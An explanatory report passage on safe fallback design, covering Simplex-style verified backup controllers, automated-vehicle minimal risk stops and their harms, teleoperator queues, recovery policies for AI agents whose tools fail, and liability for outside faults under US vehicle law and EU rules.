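Control engineers address the problem of the untested backup differently, by making the backup simple enough to verify in advance. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarises a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Sha argued that building several different versions of a program can make a system either more or less reliable, and that having a simple, reliable core to handle the critical functions matters more. His Simplex design has a complex controller that normally runs the system, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

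*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains fallback logic with two sorting programs. One is fast but nobody can verify it, and the other is slow but proven correct. A verified component lets the fast program reorder the list but not add, delete or change anything. If the fast program finishes in time and the list is in order, the system uses the result. Otherwise the slow program sorts the list, so the final list is correct however bad the fast program is.

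This works because it is easy to check that a list is in order. It may be impossible to check whether a steering command is correct, so the monitor checks whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. If it could, the monitor allows the command. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight software is complex, and its backup uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can handle. The backup's long use on the 747 also partly answers Gabrielson's objection.

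Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied the design to a neural network that balances an upright pendulum. Their monitor computes

$$V = x^{\mathsf T} P x$$

where $x$ contains the angles and speeds, and $P$ is a matrix chosen so that the simple controller should be able to recover from any state with $V$ below 1. If only the pole's angle mattered and the simple controller could recover from up to 10 degrees, $V$ would be (angle/10)². The simple controller takes over when $V$ reaches 1 and hands back control only when $V$ falls below 0.1, at about 3 degrees. With a single threshold, the two controllers might keep switching back and forth.

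They also tested a small rover that drove along a corridor. Its monitor used lidar to divide the space ahead into zones, with a lower speed limit in each nearer zone and a full stop in the nearest. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 ms. A person then had to acknowledge the stop before the neural network could drive again.

This protects the rover from a bad controller, but not necessarily from external faults. The monitor, the simple controller and the neural network all use the same lidar, so dirt on it that hid an obstacle would affect all three. Nesti and colleagues also set the speed limits by experiment, because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor. On a wet floor, the rover might need more room to stop than the zones allow. Sha says the guarantee holds only for a stated set of faults, so it doesn't cover fog unless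 the designer included fog in that set.

The monitor is often the hardest part to get right. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge in the design. If the monitor switches too late, the simple controller can't recover, and if it switches too early, the complex one is hardly ever in control. In principle, the pendulum's monitor should have checked the predicted next state, but Nesti and colleagues had it check the current one, partly to save computing time, and saw no failures from doing so. They also report that the design made the hardware and software considerably more complex.

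Later versions relax some of Sha's requirements. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup with checks while the system runs, so the backup can be a neural network too. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, note that in the traditional design the backup stays in control forever once it takes over. Their version can return control to the neural network and retrain it after a mistake.

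*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup need not do everything the main controller does. An aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground has only one fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). A similarly simple fallback is much harder to find for a chatbot that gives medical advice, because no simple program can tell which answers are safe.

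### When stopping is dangerous

The simple manoeuvre for a road vehicle is usually to stop. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that the resulting minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available at the time and may still be unsafe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a vehicle has to assess its surroundings to minimise risk. A car that brakes without doing this isn't minimising risk, even if it happens to stop somewhere safe.

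Suppose fog impairs a car's sensors on a fast road with no hard shoulder. If the car stops in its lane, 200 vehicles will approach before help arrives, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting it, so the risk of a collision is about 2%. If it crawls on with its remaining sensors, the risk is 0.5% per kilometre. The car should therefore keep going if the nearest exit is one kilometre away, but stop if it is five kilometres away, where the risk of driving on reaches about 2.5%. A fixed rule, whether to always stop or to always drive to the next exit, would be wrong in one of these cases. Kröger and Brettin cite proposals for limited modes like this crawl, such as driving more slowly in freezing conditions.

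*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of stops that caused harm or obstruction. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked traffic. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several automated cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked the road, including a ramp. In 2026, an automated car stopped in the road in Austin and obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to a fatal shooting, until emergency workers moved the car by hand. These cases come mostly from news reports and official hearings and, like other incident files, don't show how often such stops happen.

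Pulling over can also hurt people. Tandon and colleagues describe a pedestrian pinned under an automated car and blame the car's sudden stop. But they also report in a table that the car dragged the pedestrian, so its movement must have caused at least some of the harm. They want cars to understand gestures and spoken instructions from police and other officials, which would have helped in Austin, but such cars would also have to recognise impostors.

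Moving off again after a stop is also difficult. Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may do so only after its own checks, a human operator, or both confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. An international standard always requires a person. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for moving a car whose fault persists or that has only partly failed, for example by losing its backup power supply. In Switzerland, if the car can't move off by itself, only a driver at the scene may move it.

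Stops in unsafe places may also go uncounted. In April 2026 SAE, an engineering standards body, noted that draft UN rules would not require a report when a vehicle reaches its minimal risk condition in an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

### The queue for human help

Asking a person works only while there are enough people. Suppose a power cut darkens traffic lights across a city where a company runs 800 robotaxis. Each car meets 15 dark signals an hour and asks for help at 5% of them, which makes

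$$800 \times 15 \times 0.05 = 600$$

requests an hour. Eight people who each handle 60 an hour can clear 480. After an hour, 120 requests are waiting. The staff clear eight a minute, so a new request waits 15 minutes, and the car behind it stands at a junction for all that time.

This assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, but a waiting car meets no more signals and so makes no new requests. With that correction, the wait after an hour is closer to 11 minutes. The queue keeps growing until 160 cars are waiting and the other 640 make exactly 480 requests an hour. At that point, a fifth of the fleet is stopped and each request takes 20 minutes.

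A small outage would not reveal the shortage. If only 40 cars are in the affected area, they make 30 requests an hour, and the eight people have little to do. A fleet can therefore outgrow its staff without anyone noticing, which is close to what Waymo described after the San Francisco blackout. Two more people would raise capacity to 600 requests an hour, but that would only match demand, so a queue would still form whenever several requests came at once. If the cars requested help at only 3% of signals, they would make 360 requests an hour, which eight people could handle easily. The cars would then handle 240 more junctions an hour without help, perhaps some of them wrongly.

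The calculation also assumes that people work at a steady pace. Kröger and Brettin expect more errors when an operator goes suddenly from having little to do to heavy demand, possibly with incomplete data. The operator has to understand the scene inside and outside the car, confirm that the cause has gone and plan a way back into traffic, which could easily take more than a minute. Designers can also filter out requests about problems that would resolve themselves. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a train that sends a request for help only if an obstacle is still there after 20 seconds, so a person who quickly steps off the track does not add to the queue.

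### Recovery policies for agents

An AI agent whose tool fails has much the same options, and a program around the model can choose between them. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, tested whether matching the response to the fault helps. Their program retries after a timeout, fetches fresh data if the data are stale, repairs a malformed request, and checks a third source if two disagree. They compared it with other policies, including one that only retries and one that discards the attempt and plans again.

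In 9,000 simulated runs on 100 tasks, with fault rates from zero to 50% per step, the matched policy succeeded 98.8% of the time. Retrying alone achieved 94.5%, planning again 93.8%, and a fixed sequence with no recovery 70.1%. The table shows success rates in runs where a fault occurred, for four of the seven fault types.

| Fault | Retry only | Plan again | Matched response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale data | 73.1% | 64.6% | 100.0% |
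| Contradictory evidence | 85.7% | 68.6% | 100.0% |
| Timeout | 62.9% | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| Unavailable tool | 64.4% | 44.0% | 75.3% |

The matched policy's advantage shrinks when the agent may make more recovery attempts. With one attempt, it succeeded in 94.0% of runs, compared with 88.2% for planning again and 85.3% for retrying. With five, all three exceeded 99%. Matching is therefore most useful when a user is waiting or each attempt is expensive. However, it made more tool and model calls than retrying, about 3.3 per task compared with 2.2.

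A plain retry overcame stale data 73% of the time in this benchmark, but retries didn't help with stale data in Mazumder and Lia's test. This is probably because the benchmark redraws its faults at each attempt, so a second lookup can return good data. With a real database, the gap between the two policies would probably be wider.

For silent failures, the program also needs a verifier that checks the result. When tools returned plausible wrong values, the policies without a verifier passed on a wrong answer in 13.2% to 17.6% of runs, and the matched policy with a verifier never did. But the verifier checked results against the benchmark's own success criteria, and no company has such an answer key in normal use. Suresh Babu and Agrawal say the result does not guarantee the same outcome outside their test, and that the tasks and faults they wrote may favour their method.

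Most of these runs used a simulated agent. When a real language model attempted 15 tasks twice each, all three recovery policies succeeded every time. With the verifier switched off, one of the 30 attempts failed, which could be chance. The researchers advise more caution when a tool makes purchases or changes accounts, with stronger checks and possibly a person's approval. Their tools were all local simulations, so the success rates don't account for the harm from a recovery that goes wrong, such as paying the same bill twice.

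## Who answers for an outside cause

If an agent pays a bill twice because the network lost the first confirmation, somebody has to bear the cost. The agent's developer can point out that the network belongs to another company. The customer can reply that networks lose messages every day, so the developer should have prepared for it.

### Two views of responsibility

On one view, developers should answer only for what they make and control. They can't stop a storm, repair a phone network or inspect every change another company makes to its software. If they had to pay for the harm from all of these, they would in effect be insuring other people's mistakes, and those people would have less reason to be careful. Companies tend to make this argument about particular events. In the 1970s, General Motors blamed broken truck wheels on owners who had overloaded their trucks. Waymo likewise attributed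 the gridlock in San Francisco mainly to the size of the power cut.

The opposing view is that designers must plan for any condition they can foresee, so a product that can't handle such a condition is defective. NHTSA takes roughly this position. Among consumer groups, the Center for Auto Safety (2016) supported NHTSA's claim to broad authority over defects in new vehicle technology, and Consumer Reports (2016) urged the agency to investigate and act on such defects aggressively.

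Separating the cause from the response reduces the conflict between the two views. The second view is most convincing when a simple precaution would have worked, like the bank's one-line check. The first is stronger when only another company knew about a change and a reasonable check would have missed it.

### Weather and US vehicle law

Under US law, NHTSA can order a recall if a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. In an enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) cites a 1975 ruling in the General Motors case that a vehicle is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation", including failures from foreseeable misuse by owners. The number only has to be more than trivial, and NHTSA doesn't have to identify the engineering cause.

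The bulletin does not discuss weather directly, but people normally drive in rain, fog and low sun, so failures in these conditions can count toward a defect. In its Tesla inquiry, NHTSA calls the conditions that impaired the cameras "common roadway conditions". A condition's rarity is only a partial defence. If a car meets a flooded road once in a million trips and drives into one flood in ten, it fails once in ten million trips. But NHTSA gives low frequency less weight when the possible harm is serious, and it may treat a defect that causes a loss of control as a safety defect however few crashes it expects. NHTSA also names loss of control as the danger in its letter on the Waymo recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

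Manufacturers don't have to build vehicles that "never fail", but NHTSA wants them to consider designs that stay reasonably safe after a failure. It also says a driver assistance system may pose an unreasonable risk if it isn't designed for foreseeable situations in which an inattentive driver must take over. One commenter on the draft wanted constant monitoring and reporting, because some defects show no outward sign and others arise when two systems fail to work together. NHTSA left that option open without adopting it.

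The bulletin is guidance and does not have the force of law. Waymo voluntarily recalled its cars, and NHTSA has made no finding against Tesla, so neither case has required a court to decide whether poor handling of weather is a defect. Recalls only correct vehicles, so injured people have to seek compensation separately, usually under state law.

### Hazards without a malfunction

Engineers have their own standard for such cases, ISO 21448, published in 2022, which covers hazards that arise in road vehicles even though no part has broken. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. In the earlier example of a dark car 80 metres away in dense fog, the camera works as its maker intended but can barely distinguish the car from the road. In ISO 21448's terms, the fog is a triggering condition and the camera's limited ability is a functional insufficiency.

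The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones through analysis and testing, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road, and keep looking for new hazards after release.

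The standard lets a company keep its cars off the road in conditions they can't handle, as Waymo did when it tightened its weather limits. It sets no universal figure for acceptable risk, so each company has to justify its own. The standard is voluntary, but it could still matter in court. A company would struggle to explain why it never considered fog, and if it had listed fog as a trigger but done nothing about it, its own records would show the neglect.

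### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses external faults more directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. It specifically includes those arising from interaction with people or other systems, so its wording covers a changed database.

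Article 15 also lets developers achieve robustness through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. It requires resilience but leaves the method open. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, describes one method, a mechanism that safely interrupts the system when certain anomalies occur or the system operates outside set limits. This would suit a model that scores job applications, since people can review them the next day, but a hospital alarm that switches itself off stops protecting patients.

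The phrase "as resilient as possible" is hard to apply without technical standards, many of which are still in preparation. Under almost any reading, a company would have to run a simple check for missing data. It is much less clear whether the company must also pay for a second sensor or a second cloud supplier.

The European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This resembles a data contract, but the article does not list notice of changes as a required term, so a careful provider should ask for it. Suppliers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose AI models are exempt.

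If one company turns another's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider generally has to explain the system's known limitations and failure modes. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a European think tank, points out that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles the EU AI Act defines.

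None of these duties applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or critical infrastructure. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The delay covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, and these include Articles 15 and 25. Road vehicles are largely outside both articles because the EU regulates them through separate approval rules.

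### What a manufacturer controls

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), determines who must compensate people harmed by a defective product. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product, even if it runs on a remote server. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help a customer whose payment the bank wrongly blocked.

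Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from something still within their control, such as software, a connected service or the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control if it connects or supplies a component itself, or agrees to let another company do so. It also keeps control of a product as long as it can supply updates.

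The directive's preamble gives examples of where this control ends.

| Situation | Within the manufacturer's control? |
|---|---|
| Another company updates a smart appliance with the manufacturer's consent | Yes |
| A television's maker presents it as including a video app that the buyer must download from another company | Yes |
| A manufacturer recommends certain brands of connected device | Not for that reason alone |
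| A product can technically connect to other companies' products | Not for that reason alone |
| The customer's internet access fails | No, but the product may be defective if it becomes unsafe offline |

The last row divides responsibility between the two views. The directive calls it unreasonable to hold manufacturers liable for poor internet access, but says products should stay safe without a connection. A robotaxi that stopped in a live lane whenever it lost its connection could therefore be defective, even if another company ran the network. By contrast, a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system can count as part of the product, so the navigation system's maker may be liable for errors in that supply.

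Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with the one in question. Warnings alone can't make an otherwise defective product safe. If a defect and another company's mistake together cause harm, the mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person.

The directive applies to products first sold or put into use from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", while the old rules covered only products from before that date, so neither covered products released that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the wording to "after 8 December". The old rules will still apply to a model sold in 2025 even if it fails in 2028, unless a later update changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

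### A hospital changes its records

Suppose that in late 2028 a hospital in the EU buys a model that warns nurses of possible sepsis. In 2029 the hospital replaces its records software, and the new software stores breathing rate under a different code. The model's software substitutes an average value for the missing rate, so the model fails to warn nurses about several patients with sepsis. One of them suffers permanent kidney damage and claims €300,000.

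The AI Act's duties for medical devices start in August 2028, though they could still change before then. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to keep medical devices fully within the Act. MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, wants a pending revision of the medical device rules to address its concerns about parallel duties. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position on that revision in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU. The device rules already require makers to reduce risks from how their software interacts with surrounding IT systems.

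The supplier's liability depends mainly on whether the missing check made the model defective. Hospitals replace their records software, as the one in Boston did, so the supplier could have foreseen the change and programmed the model to raise an error when breathing rates disappeared for every patient at once. Under the European Union's directive, a court must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, and a sepsis warning is arguably such a product. An instruction to retest the model after any software change would help the supplier, but it would not excuse an otherwise defective design.

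The supplier might argue that the model worked when it was sold. The patient could reply that the check was missing from the start, so the defect was already there. If the court decided that the defect arose in 2029, the supplier's ability to send updates would matter. The directive's main text removes the defence when a product lacks an update "necessary to maintain safety", which could include an update for the new codes. But the preamble discusses such updates mainly in connection with cybersecurity and says the directive creates no duty to provide them. So it is uncertain whether a supplier has to adapt its model to a customer's new software.

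Whether the company that sold the records software is liable depends partly on who connected the software to the model. If the model's supplier made the connection or agreed to it, the records software may count as a component within the supplier's control. The records company would then share liability if its software was defective, but a defect would be hard to prove because the software recorded every breathing rate correctly. If the hospital's staff made the connection through a general-purpose interface, the fact that the interface allowed it would not show that the model's supplier had agreed.

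The records company may not have to notify the model's supplier of the new codes either. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* describes the suppliers covered by Article 25 as those whose components or services the provider incorporates into its AI system. A records company chosen by the hospital might not fit this description. In that case, only the hospital would have dealt with both companies, so it would be best placed to tell the model's supplier about the codes.

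The hospital's own duties depend on what it knew and did. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, it has to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the model and make sure any input data it controls suit the model's purpose. A court would ask whether the hospital told the supplier about the new software and tested the model before relying on it again. The directive does not normally make a hospital liable for using someone else's product, but national negligence law might. If the hospital had substantially modified the model itself, it could also take on a provider's duties under the AI Act.

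Suppose a court finds the model defective and the hospital negligent. The patient can still claim the full €300,000 from the supplier. If national law divides responsibility equally, the supplier may recover €150,000 from the hospital. A contract between them can change that division but can't reduce the patient's claim against the supplier.

The patient would still have to prove that the defect caused the injury, although the directive makes this easier. A court can order the supplier to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the supplier refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

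Rerunning the model with the correct breathing rate would give the best evidence. If it then raised an alarm, the changed code would explain why it hadn't done so before. If nobody had kept the data, the supplier could argue that the model might have missed this patient anyway. That would be a serious argument for a model that catches only a third of sepsis cases, like the one at Michigan. The patient could answer that courts must presume a causal link when the harm is typical of the defect, but it is unclear how far this presumption helps when a model often misses cases even with correct data.

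Courts will have to settle these questions as claims are brought. The new directive covers products only from December 2026, so no claims could arise under it before then. EU countries must publish their final appeal judgments in such cases, and the European Commission must collect them in a public database.
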